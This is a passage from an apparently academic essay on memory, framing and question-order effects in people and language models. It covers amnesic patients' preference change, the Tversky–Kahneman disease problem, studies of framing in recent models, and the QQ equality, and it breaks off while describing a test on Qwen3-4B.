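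A meta-analysis in *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings* found that people who misremembered which painting they had first chosen were much more likely to reverse their choice later. But a person who barely preferred one painting would be likely both to forget her choice and to choose differently next time, so forgetting may not have caused the reversals.

### Patients who forgot what they had chosen

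People with anterograde amnesia have a greatly reduced ability to form new memories they can consciously recall, so they can forget a whole episode, while healthy respondents forget only a number on a scale. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) studied people with this condition in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* to learn how a choice affects the attitudes behind it. After choosing between two things they like about equally, people tend to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict, which they relieve by changing the attitude. This seems to require remembering what they did.

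Twelve amnesic patients and 12 healthy people of similar age ranked 15 art prints from most to least liked. The experimenters then asked whether they would rather hang at home the pair they had ranked 4th and 10th or the pair they had ranked 6th and 12th. Later they ranked all 15 prints again. The chosen pair gained an average of 2.33 places on the rejected pair among the patients, and 1.98 among the healthy people. Equivalent pairs hardly moved in another set of prints, where participants were not asked to choose.

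Finally, the experimenters asked the participants to find the four prints and say which they had chosen. Both groups were bad at picking the four out of the 15. For the prints they did identify, the controls correctly said whether they had chosen or rejected them 91 per cent of the time, and the patients 44 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that attitudes can change to fit a choice, and stay changed, without any conscious memory of the choice. They acknowledged that the change might have happened at the moment of choosing, while the patients still had the choice in mind.

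In 2010, however, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that experiments of this kind can find a change in attitudes where there is none. Suppose a woman rates two prints 7 out of 10 each, but her ratings are a little noisy, and her true liking is 8 for the first and 6 for the second. She chooses the first because she prefers it. When she rates the prints again, she happens to give them 8 and 6. The chosen print has gone up a point and the rejected one has gone down a point, as dissonance theory predicts, but her liking for both has stayed the same. The experimenter could have inferred from her choice that her first rating was too low for the chosen print and too high for the rejected one.

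Chen and Risen's argument assumes that ratings reflect preferences imperfectly and that preferences at least partly guide choices. They offered a theorem to show that stable preferences would then always produce the effect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is wrong as stated, although a narrower version holds.

The objection doesn't depend on the theorem, because Chen and Risen also tested it. They had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th the first time. Half made the choice before the second ranking, as usual, and the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the other. The rest chose after the second ranking, so the choice could not have affected it, but the print they later chose had still gained 1.75 places. In a second experiment, with 100 students who knew they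 would be given the print they chose, the gains were 1.94 and 0.94 places, which is borderline evidence that choosing has some effect of its own. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled four studies that had dealt with the problem and got an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the older experiments.

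Izuma and Murayama apply the objection to the amnesia study. People who haven't made their choice yet can't remember it, but they still show the effect, so finding it in amnesic patients doesn't establish that the patients' attitudes changed. The study's other set of prints can't rule out the objection, because the patients made no choice among those prints that could reveal which ones they really preferred.

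Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, repeated the comparison with this problem in mind. Episodic memory is memory for events in one's own life. They tested 12 patients with a milder memory impairment and a matched control group, using holiday destinations instead of prints. Participants rated each destination twice. They chose between the destinations in some pairs after the first rating, and in other pairs after the second. If choosing changes preferences, the chosen destination should gain more when the choice comes between the ratings. This happened in both groups, but only for choices that the participants remembered. For forgotten choices, the patients still showed a large effect, as the patients in 2001 had, but it was no larger than when the choice came after both ratings. Chammat and colleagues conclude that preferences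 change after a choice only if the person remembers the choice.

Their results for healthy people fit an earlier set of experiments, *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, which found a strong correlation between changes in preference and memory of the choice. The results for patients are harder to interpret. A choice counted as remembered if the participant was right about both destinations, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by guessing. The patients were right 26.8 per cent of the time. If they guessed whenever they didn't remember, they remembered only about 2 per cent of their choices, and about nine in ten of the choices counted as remembered were lucky guesses. Chammat and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a stricter analysis that also required the patients to report remembering, with the same outcome. But the group was small, and the study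 didn't randomly assign choices to be remembered or forgotten. So the 2001 result no longer establishes that attitudes can change without memory of the choice, though Chammat and colleagues' study doesn't quite rule this out.

### Whether the patients still have beliefs

Such patients forget their answers and still believe things, which suggests that having a credence doesn't require remembering one's answers. The dispute about attitude change barely affects this conclusion, because on either account something in the patients outlasted their memory of the choice. If Lieberman and colleagues were right, it was a new attitude. If Chen and Risen's objection explains the result, it was the preferences the patients had from the start, which both their choices and their later rankings reflected.

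A rough calculation supports this. If the patients had ranked the prints at random the second time, both pairs would have ended up at the same average rank, so the pair that started higher would have dropped. Across both groups in the experiment, 64 per cent of participants chose the pair that started higher. At that rate, the chosen pair would have dropped by about half a place on average. Among the patients, it rose by 2.33 places.

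However, the experiments concern liking, whereas a credence is about what is true, and neither team asked patients how probable anything was. The 2001 study does report that the 12 patients had an average IQ of 98.8, close to the population average of 100. The Wechsler test used to measure IQ includes questions about vocabulary and general knowledge, so someone who had lost most of what they had learned would find it hard to get an ordinary score. The patients averaged 59.4 on a test of delayed memory, which also has a population average of 100.

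Suppose one of these patients learned at school that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper. She says so, forgets the conversation, and says so again an hour later. She would also accept the same bets on it both times. It would be odd to claim that she stopped believing it in between. To keep a credence about something she already knows, she needs to remember the fact but not her earlier answer. A model has something comparable to memory of facts in its weights.

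We would still say that a patient who forgets new evidence has beliefs, even though credences are supposed to respond to evidence and she can't revise hers for long. If someone shows her a reliable atlas in which the Dnieper is longer, she may change her mind and then go back to her old view once she has forgotten the atlas. We would call that view an out-of-date belief. A model that learns something in one conversation and no longer has it in the next is in much the same position.

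A patient with amnesia may answer 0.80 to one wording of a question and 0.60 to another. Her amnesia explains why she didn't notice the mismatch, but not which number, if either, is her credence. The same is true of a model asked in two fresh contexts. The lack of memory removes one ground for criticising the answers, but they are still inconsistent.

The patients also keep several things that a model in a fresh context lacks. Their average attention score was 98.2, close to normal, and they can hold information in mind until something distracts them. A patient could probably choose a number from 1 to 10 and keep it to herself for a few seconds, which a standard model can't do unless it writes the number down. She usually also remembers her life before the illness, so she may recognise an opinion as one she has held for years. A model's weights hold no record of its past conversations unless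 somebody has trained it on them.

A person's body and mood carry over from one question to the next, whether or not she remembers the first. Her first answer may also change her preferences in a way she can't report, though Lieberman and Chammat disagree about this. In a model, a choice made in one fresh context can't affect a rating in another. But if the model's ratings and choices were noisy signs of the same lasting disposition, the chosen item would still seem to gain in rating, for the reason Chen and Risen gave.

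## The same choice described in two ways

The wording of a question can sway someone even if she hears it only once and has no earlier answer to remember. The best-known example is a disease problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981 in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. In it, the United States expects an outbreak to kill 600 people and has to choose between two programmes. One will save 200 people. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

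In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report that 72 per cent of 152 respondents chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people for sure over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme. Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. The starting point is 600 deaths when the question is about lives saved, so every life counts as a gain, but it is no deaths when the question is about deaths, so every death counts as a loss.

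### How many people would switch

This was a between-person design, in which each participant sees one version and the researchers compare groups. The 50-point gap implies that at least half of all people would change their choice with the wording.

Suppose that the two groups were alike, and that each person has one answer she would give to each version. Let *a* be the percentage who would choose the sure option both times. The group results then fix the rest:

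| | Sure option when told of deaths | Gamble when told of deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option when told of lives saved | *a* | 72 − *a* | 72 |
| Gamble when told of lives saved | 22 − *a* | 6 + *a* | 28 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The people who would switch are in the top middle and bottom left cells, and they add up to

$$(72 - a) + (22 - a) = 94 - 2a$$

Since only 22 per cent chose the sure option when told of deaths, *a* can't be more than 22, and it can't be less than 0. If it is 22, then 50 per cent would switch, all of them from the sure option to the gamble. If it is 0, then 94 per cent would switch, 72 per cent in that direction and 22 per cent in the other, and only the 6 per cent who always gamble would be consistent. The experiment can't tell these cases apart. (With about 150 people in each group, sampling error makes the true range a little wider still.)

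People may not have a fixed answer to each version either. Perhaps everyone has the same 72 per cent chance of choosing the sure option after one wording and the same 22 per cent chance after the other. If one person answered both versions independently, the two answers would then differ 62 per cent of the time, and the group results would look just as they did.

A researcher can put both versions to the same language model in as many fresh contexts as she likes, so both percentages describe a single model and she doesn't need bounds. If the model chooses the sure option in 72 per cent of contexts with one wording and 22 per cent with the other, the wording has changed its probability of choosing that option by 50 points. Each conversation includes only one version, but they all start from the same weights, so the researcher knows how the model would probably have answered the other version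 in each one.

### When one person answers both versions

A researcher can find out how many people switch by having each participant answer every version (a within-person design). But the first answer may affect the second.

In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) tested whether people who think harder are less open to framing. They gave 292 Princeton students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and different names for the programmes. They also used a questionnaire on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking to split the students into a more and a less thoughtful half.

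The students' first answers showed the usual framing effect, as 25 per cent of those who started with the lives-saved version chose the gamble, compared with 57 per cent of those who started with the deaths version. Thoughtfulness made no difference to this effect, but 79 per cent of the more thoughtful half made the same choice both times, compared with 65 per cent of the less thoughtful half. In an earlier experiment with 365 students and seven framing problems, LeBoeuf and Shafir asked half the participants to justify their choices, but this didn't reduce the framing effects either.

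Overall, 72 per cent of the students were consistent on the disease problem, 21 per cent switched in the expected direction, and 7 per cent switched the other way. The net shift was therefore 14 points, less than half of the 32-point difference between the two groups' first answers.

The 14 points are an average over both rounds, and the two groups were about equal in size. If the first answers differed by 32 points, the second answers must have differed by about 4 points in the opposite direction, because the average of 32 and −4 is 14. If everyone had repeated their first choice, the second answers would have differed by 32 points in the opposite direction, since those now reading about deaths had first read about lives saved. The difference would have been 32 points in the usual direction if everyone had answered afresh. The actual figure is about halfway between these, so the students'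 second answers seem to depend roughly as much on their first answer as on the wording in front of them.

LeBoeuf and Shafir think this happens because some people notice that the second problem is the same as the first and adjust their answer to be consistent. They think thoughtful people notice this more often. They add that these people avoid inconsistency but not the influence of the frame, since the first frame helped produce the answer they stick to. Another possible explanation is that the first description anchors people, so they keep seeing the problem in its terms.

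Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, in *Framing, Fast and Slow*, tested 1,846 people in two sessions at least a day apart. Some participants answered one version of every problem in each session, while others saw both versions of a problem side by side. Seeing both at once made people more consistent. But when the researchers varied the order of the two versions on the page, people who read the gain version first were more likely to choose the certain option in both. The order shouldn't matter to someone who has worked out what she prefers, so this suggests anchoring. This is compatible with people recognizing that the problems are the same, though. A person may notice this, feel that she ought to give one answer, and have nothing better to go on than her first answer.

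Whether people notice seems to depend on how close together the two versions are. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite a study in which the versions came a week apart and thoughtfulness no longer predicted consistency. But Lawson and colleagues found that people who did well on tests of numeracy and reflection were more consistent even when the versions came on different days. Some may have remembered the first version, while others may have done the arithmetic each time and reached the same view of the problem.

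Many people who notice the conflict cannot resolve it. Kahneman and Tversky report that respondents who see their conflicting answers are typically puzzled. Even after rereading the problems, they want to play safe when the outcomes are described as lives saved, gamble when they are described as lives lost, and be consistent. Frisch's *True and Pseudo Framing Effects* reports that 31 students rated their preference between the programmes from 1 to 10 for each version. The two ratings differed for 65 per cent of them, though a ten-point scale makes small differences easy to record. When they later compared the versions directly, only 10 per cent said that the two should be treated differently. By contrast, 80 per cent defended their different answers to a problem about playing tennis with a painful elbow, where one version mentioned that they had already paid for a club membership. Economists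 think the payment shouldn't matter, but these students thought it should, so on their own view they had made no mistake.

Wyszynski and Diederich (2022) explain in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* that framing effects are often smaller when the same people see both versions, which researchers usually attribute to participants noticing the similarity. The similarity was hard to notice in their own data, which came from 43 students who each made hundreds of choices, each within one or three seconds, while the number of people at risk and the odds changed from trial to trial. The students took the gamble about 40 per cent of the time when the options described lives saved and about 60 per cent of the time when they described deaths. The task differed too much from the original to compare this directly with the 50-point gap, but the results show a framing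 effect within individuals who had little chance to correct themselves.

### Models that see one version at a time

Researchers have put problems like this to many models, usually in separate conversations. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used the disease outbreak and three similar scenarios, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario had a gain and a loss version. Every run was a new conversation, and each model answered 120 times per frame without further information. In other runs, the model could first choose up to four of seven "cards" with details about the options, such as their cost or worst outcome.

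| Model | Safe choice, gain wording (%) | Safe choice, loss wording (%) | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 32 |

Without cards, four of the six models had a gap larger than the 50 points between Kahneman and Tversky's groups. The cards narrowed the gap for most of them, perhaps because one card described outcomes as saved and another as lost, so a model that opened both saw both wordings. But most of the details on the cards also counted against the gamble, so a model that chose the safe option more often after reading them may have been responding to new reasons rather than overcoming the frame.

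All six models answered without writing a reasoning trace first, which may matter a great deal. Chandramouli and Gernand report that *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that the frame affected conversational models but not reasoning models. That fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that the strongest models' decisions about testing patients hardly depended on how the instructions described the stakes.

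But reasoning doesn't protect models from framing in every task. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice about 240 serious decisions, such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. One version of a prompt might give a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome, and the other a 40 per cent chance of not getting it. The models received each version as a separate query and had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 63 per cent for GPT-4o mini, and still 33 per cent for GPT-5 and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before they answer.

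Only 0.63 per cent of cases switched between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain", when the prompt gave the chance of success, to "no", when it gave the chance of failure. Random variation can't explain most of the changes. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues repeated conversational versions of some prompts with three of the models, answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for answers to different wordings.

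One likely reason these results differ from Ge's is that the disease problem gives a reasoning model something to calculate. Both programmes save 200 people on average, and a model that calculates this can apply the same tie-breaking rule whatever the wording. No similar calculation settles whether someone should accept a treatment with a 60 per cent chance of success, so the description can influence the answer more.

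The experiment that covered the most models also found a large gap, but the result is harder to interpret. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine that every living person must choose A or B, and ran each prompt 20 times per model in fresh sessions. One prompt stated that anyone who chooses A will survive, and that those who choose B will die if less than half of people choose it. The models chose B 4.3 per cent of the time in response to this prompt. The other prompt stated that those who choose B will die if more than half choose A, and that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. With this wording, the models chose B 68.8 per cent of the time.

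Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent, but each omits something the other includes. The first says that everyone who chooses A survives. The second doesn't explicitly say this for the case where A wins, though a reader would probably assume it. Only the second says that a majority for B saves everyone. A model that makes the obvious assumptions faces the same problem both times, but a model that uses only the stated facts faces two different problems. Some of the 64.5-point difference may therefore be a response to different information rather than a framing effect.

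### A model that may know the experiment

A fresh context doesn't remove what a model learned about psychology in training. The disease problem appears in textbooks and many articles, usually with its results. Most people who took part in the original experiment had presumably never come across it, whereas a model may have been trained on hundreds of accounts of how participants are expected to answer. This familiarity is a kind of memory stored in the weights, so it is present in every new conversation.

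Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate a model's own tendency from its knowledge of the experiment. He gave gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, either the textbook problem or a similar one about an invented logistics failure. The instructions described the problem as a framing study in some runs and as a routine task in others. The framing effect is the difference in the share of sure choices between the gain and loss versions.

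When the instructions didn't mention framing, the effect was 0.02 for the textbook disease problem and 0.019 for the invented one, because the model nearly always chose the sure option. When they did, the effect rose to 0.62 and 0.79. The model apparently produced the famous result once it had been told which result was being tested. It may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and answered accordingly. It can't have been reciting the published percentages for the disease problem, since the effect was larger on the invented one.

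In the named runs, adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement reversed the effect, which became −0.32 on the textbook problem. Neither number seems to reflect a lasting preference about risk.

Bose tested framing on one model with one scenario of each kind, and he told the model what the study was about. He didn't test whether it would have recognised the problem without being told, or whether a misleading label would have had the same effect. His result also can't explain the gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand found, since their prompts didn't announce a framing experiment and most of their scenarios were new. Still, his result means that a textbook effect in a model has at least two possible causes. Familiarity could also hide an effect, if a model recognises the problem and gives the answer it has learned is rational. A person who has taken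 a course on decision-making is in a similar position, and psychologists would hesitate to use her as a typical participant.

### Matching the design for people and models

A model that answers the two versions in separate contexts is comparable to two people who each see one version, because neither the second person nor the model in the second context can see the first answer and notice a conflict. The six models' gaps of 27 to 79 points are therefore best compared with the 50-point gap between Kahneman and Tversky's groups and the 32-point gap in LeBoeuf and Shafir's first answers. The worst models were more easily swayed than people, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was not, and Bose's model showed almost no effect until he named the experiment.

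The counterpart of a person who answers both versions is a model that gets both in one thread, a continuing conversation whose text includes its first answer. The model could then notice the equivalence and correct itself, or it could anchor on what it had already written. A consistent pair of answers would be as ambiguous as it is in a person. (Long threads bring other influences, which need experiments of their own.)

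The 72 per cent of students who were consistent could draw on their first answer when giving their second, but a model asked in two fresh contexts cannot. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that people have steadier preferences. When LeBoeuf and Shafir looked only at first answers, the wording swayed the students who were best at being consistent as much as it swayed the rest.

Chandramouli and Gernand also tested people, but with a different design. They gave the original four scenarios to 198 students, who answered all of them in one sitting, with the two gain scenarios first. No student saw the same scenario in both frames, whereas the models saw every topic in both frames, in a new conversation each time. Among the students' decisions made with one card or none, the sure option was 19 points more popular in the gain scenarios, but this difference could reflect the topics or the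 order as well as the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand call the human comparison exploratory, and it can't show that students are less susceptible to framing than models.

### What a choice of words can tell the listener

Contrary to the assumption so far, Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that someone who answers the two versions differently hasn't necessarily made a mistake, even when the two descriptions are logically equivalent. A listener learns both what a speaker said and that the speaker chose to say it that way. If speakers tend to choose one description in certain circumstances, the choice is evidence about those circumstances.

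They tested this with a die. When people rolled a die with one black side and five white sides, and black came up in three of six rolls, 83 per cent described the result by the number of black rolls. When five sides were black, only 36 per cent did. People tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected, and listeners pick up on this. They were more likely to hand over a cup that had started full when asked for a "half-empty" cup than when asked for a "half-full" one. So a patient whose doctor mentions a treatment's 20 per cent death rate rather than its 80 per cent survival rate has some reason to suspect that the death rate is unusually high.

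For the disease problem, Sher and McKenzie have only preliminary evidence. They gave people a full description of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. If a committee member starts out thinking that either preference is equally likely, then on hearing "saved" she should put the probability that the speaker prefers the sure option at

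$$\frac{0.81}{0.81 + 0.48} \approx 0.63$$

On hearing "die" she should put it at 0.19/(0.19 + 0.52), or about 0.27. The wording works as a mild recommendation, and it is not irrational to follow a recommendation from someone who may know more. But nearly everyone in this experiment described the gamble by giving both the chance of saving lives and the chance of deaths, which the standard problem doesn't do. Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether the information conveyed by a speaker's wording explains the standard effect.

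Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996), in *An information processing view of framing effects*, question whether readers realise that the two descriptions are equivalent. The original problem gives no reason why saving 200 people means that the other 400 must die. Jou and colleagues gave 320 students eight problems about lives or property. Without an explanation, 64 per cent chose the sure option in the gain version and 36 per cent in the loss version. Other students also read why some could be saved only at the expense of others, for example because there was only enough medicine for 200 patients. The framing effect disappeared in this group, with 48 per cent choosing the sure option in the gain version and 46 per cent in the loss version.

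Both objections could apply to models, which learned from text by people who choose their words for reasons. Sher and McKenzie's strongest evidence concerns descriptions of a single option by its rate of success or failure, and Zhang, Cui and colleagues' prompts used such descriptions. A user who mentions the 40 per cent chance of failure may well be more worried than one who mentions the 60 per cent chance of success, and a more cautious reply might suit her. When the prompt gave both probabilities, the recommendations changed in only 6.7 per cent of cases, about as often as they did when the same wording was repeated. One would expect this result if the choice of words had been acting as a hint, but also if the models had failed to work out the other probability. Telling them to work it out, without supplying it, reduced the changes only to 22.8 per cent, which doesn't show which explanation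 is right.

### From choices to credences

The disease problem asks people to choose, and a person can choose differently in the two versions without changing any credence. The problem includes the probabilities, so she can believe in both versions that the gamble has a one-third chance of success, yet prefer the sure option in one and the gamble in the other. In that case, only her preferences are inconsistent. By contrast, the two answers about the rivers, 0.80 and 0.60, are themselves stated credences.

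If Jou and colleagues are right, however, some framing effects involve beliefs. A reader told that 200 people will be saved may not be sure that the other 400 will die, while a reader told that 400 will die is certain of it. The two readers have different credences about the 400, and each credence is reasonable given what that reader was told.

Framing also affects credences indirectly, because researchers often infer them from choices. The earlier bet on the Danube wins one pound or loses three, so accepting it seems to show a credence above 0.75. Suppose the researcher first hands over a pound, which the person must give back if she declines the bet. If she accepts, she keeps the pound when the Danube is longer and loses four pounds when it isn't. She ends up with the same amounts as before, but declining now feels like a sure loss, and people tend to gamble to avoid one. Someone with a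 steady credence of 0.72 might refuse the first bet and accept the second, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that her confidence had risen. LeBoeuf and Shafir found a shift of this kind when they changed only the sum that participants started with. The share who chose a gamble over a guaranteed 400 dollars was 28 per cent when the outcomes looked like gains and 57 per cent when they looked like losses.

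The same caution applies to the confidence ratings in the advice study. The models rated their confidence about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale when the prompt mentioned failure. But they were rating confidence in their recommendation, which had often changed from "uncertain" to "no". A model could be surer of its advice without having changed its estimate of any fact about the world.

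*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing belief, since its questions have right answers and the facts stay fixed. In one example, a model reads about someone who wants to sue a shop that has closed, and is asked whether this is a question about courts. Other versions ask whether it is a consumer question, or state that it is not a courts question and ask the model to confirm this. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether it is a courts question and when asked to confirm that it isn't, it has contradicted itself about a fact, which no preference about risk can explain.

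Nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters often got individual questions right, yet almost never answered every version of a question correctly. That is a strict standard, because each text came with at least 54 yes-or-no questions. A model that got 95 per cent of them right, with errors at random, would get every question right for only about 6 per cent of texts. Many versions also drew attention to a detail that favoured the wrong answer, so they changed the emphasis as well as the wording. The clearest evidence about credence comes from the pairs in which only the form of the question changes.

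## Question order in younger people, older people and models

People who remember their first answer to the disease problem can make their second answer consistent with it, so memory can reduce the effect of the wording. But memory also causes context effects. An earlier question can change a later answer only if the respondent still has some of it in mind, so it should have less influence on people who forget it quickly.

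### Two questions about abortion

In 1979 the survey researchers Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether a pregnant woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she is married and doesn't want any more children. They also asked whether she should be able to get one if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. When the question about not wanting more children came first, 60.7 per cent said yes to it, but only 48.1 per cent did when it came second (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018, *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*). Support in the case of a birth defect was about the same in both orders.

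Norbert Schwarz describes later analyses which found that question order made a difference of 19.5 points among younger respondents, but that the effect shrank with age and disappeared by 65. A researcher who asks first about the woman who wants no more children will therefore conclude that older people are more opposed to abortion. If she asks about the birth defect first, she will find no difference between the age groups on the question about wanting no more children.

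Knäuper and colleagues gave people a reading test of working memory to find out whether the age difference came from memory or from older people having firmer views about abortion. People aged 20 to 40 showed the usual order effect, and so did people aged 60 to 100 who did well on the test. Only the older people who did badly showed no effect. An experiment with different questions had the same result.

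Researchers can't assign people a poor memory at random, so people with poorer memories may also have differed from the others in health or hearing. Education is a less likely explanation, since Stark and colleagues found that it made no consistent difference to the question-order effect for abortion across 12 countries. Schwarz adds that the pattern may hold only for questions that people don't care much about. Older people find it harder to put distracting thoughts aside, so an upsetting question might affect their next answer more than it would a younger person's.

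### What the earlier question does

One proposed explanation for the abortion result is contrast. Not wanting another child may seem a weaker reason for an abortion to people who have just thought about a serious birth defect. Another proposed explanation is that people don't expect an interviewer to ask the same thing twice, so after the birth-defect question they may take the next one to be about a woman whose baby is healthy.

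Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015, and their results cast doubt on both explanations. The effect appeared everywhere except Japan, with drops of 10.2 and 5.5 points in two American samples (the smaller drop was only borderline significant). In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, people supported abortion about equally for either reason when they heard that reason first. Both explanations predict that support for the woman who wants no more children should stay the same there, because there is no stronger reason to contrast or subtract, yet it fell by 10.7 points in Norway. The exact mechanism is therefore uncertain, though any explanation requires something from the first question to last until the second.

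An earlier question can leave people with a good reason to answer a later one differently. In 1948, 37 per cent of Americans said the country should let Communist reporters in to send news home. When people were first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters, the figure was 73 per cent. The usual explanation is that the first question reminds people that a rule ought to apply to both sides. Someone who believes in fairness but hadn't thought of it has learned something about her own view. It's debatable whether this is a context effect, since the first question raised a relevant consideration. A respondent who had already forgotten that question would be less affected by question order, but she might answer without considering fairness.

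### Why the order of the options works the other way

Poor memory has the opposite effect when the interviewer changes the order of the answers. In a telephone survey, Schuman and Presser asked whether divorce should be easier to obtain, more difficult, or stay as it is now. Some people heard "more difficult" second and others heard it last. Hearing it last raised the share who chose it by 5 percentage points among people aged 54 and under, which could be chance, and by 36.4 points among those aged 70 and over.

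Schwarz's explanation is that people often accept the first option they can think of a good reason for. When an interviewer reads out a list, people have little time to think about the early options, so they start with the last one they heard. This favours the last option (a recency effect), especially among people who have trouble keeping the others in mind. On paper, people start at the top, which favours the first option.

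Knäuper and colleagues checked this by asking people which of four cities they found most attractive. When someone read the list aloud, putting Washington, DC last raised its share by 24 points among older people and 8 points among younger people. When the list was written, the city did better when listed first, by a similar amount in both groups. So the age difference depends on having to remember the options.

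### What a model has in front of it

When a model answers several questions in one thread, the earlier questions stay in its context word for word, along with its own answers. In having the exact questions available, it is more like a young respondent, or someone with a printed questionnaire, than a 75-year-old on the telephone. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found that a model's earlier answer can move its next answer closer or further away, depending on the model.

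Researchers can control whether a model sees more than one question. *QSTN* (2025), which presents a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, distinguishes three methods: asking the questions one after another in the same conversation, putting them all in one prompt, or starting a new context for each. According to *SCBO* (2026), researchers running simulated surveys usually put one question in each prompt, although in real surveys one answer shapes the next. A model tested with one question per prompt can't show a question-order effect, because it never sees two questions together.

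### The Clinton and Gore poll

A Gallup poll of 1,002 Americans in September 1997 found a pattern in human answers that can be compared with order effects in models. Half of the respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was, and the rest answered in the opposite order. Each man's rating was closer to the other's when his name came second. Clinton got 50 per cent when his name came first and 57 per cent when it came second, while Gore got 68 per cent first and 60 per cent second.

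In *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, Wang and Busemeyer (2013) analysed the answers of the 879 people who said yes or no to both questions.

| Answers (per cent) | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99 | 56.25 |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 4.47 | 2.55 |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 17.67 | 19.91 |
| No to both | 28.86 | 21.30 |
| **The two answers differ** | **22.14** | **22.46** |

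The order changed how many people trusted each man, but hardly changed how many gave the two men different answers. For any two questions *A* and *B*, with the subscript showing which came first, this pattern is

$$P_{AB}(A\text{ yes},B\text{ no})+P_{AB}(A\text{ no},B\text{ yes})=P_{BA}(A\text{ yes},B\text{ no})+P_{BA}(A\text{ no},B\text{ yes})$$

Wang and Busemeyer call it the QQ equality, for "quantum question". The left side minus the right side is *q*, which should be zero. They derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum theory, in which measuring something can change its state. In their model, answering a question changes a person's state of belief, and she answers the next question from the new state.

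The derivation assumes that nothing else happens between the questions. When Gallup asked whether two disgraced baseball players should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, interviewers explained what each man had done before asking about him, and *q* was 0.15. Wang and Busemeyer's model predicts that the equality fails in such a case. Inside Science reports that Wang's team found the equality held in 70 surveys and two experiments whenever the questions came back to back.

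A much simpler process can produce the same equality, as Kang (2026) proves in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. Suppose a person says yes to *A* with probability *u* and to *B* with probability *v* when each comes first. With probability *r* she just repeats her first answer to the second question, and otherwise she answers it as if it had come first. Her answers can differ only if she doesn't repeat, so

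$$P(\text{answers differ}) = (1-r)\,[\,u(1-v) + (1-u)v\,]$$

Swapping *u* and *v* leaves this unchanged, so it is the same in both question orders. With *u* at 0.5, *v* at 0.7 and *r* at 0.4, the answers differ 30 per cent of the time in either order. Yet when each question comes second, support for *A* rises from 50 to 58 per cent and support for *B* falls from 70 to 62, much as in the poll. Real people don't seem to work quite like this. If they did, order effects should be larger when initial support for the two questions differs more, but Kang cites an analysis of the human data in which the correlation was only 0.04. Still, we can't tell how someone arrived at their answers from the fact that the answers pass the test.

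### Testing the equality on a model

Kang tested one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from real surveys, including the Clinton and Gore poll. Three were survey questions with the names changed, for instance to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, in case the model had memorised the originals. The other five were new.

For each pair of questions, Kang gave the model the first question and read off the probability of each answer. Kang then wrote each possible answer into the conversation in turn, added the second question, and read off the probabilities again. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of each pair of answers without sampling. Kang did this in both orders and counted the equality as satisfied if *q* was within 0.02 of zero.

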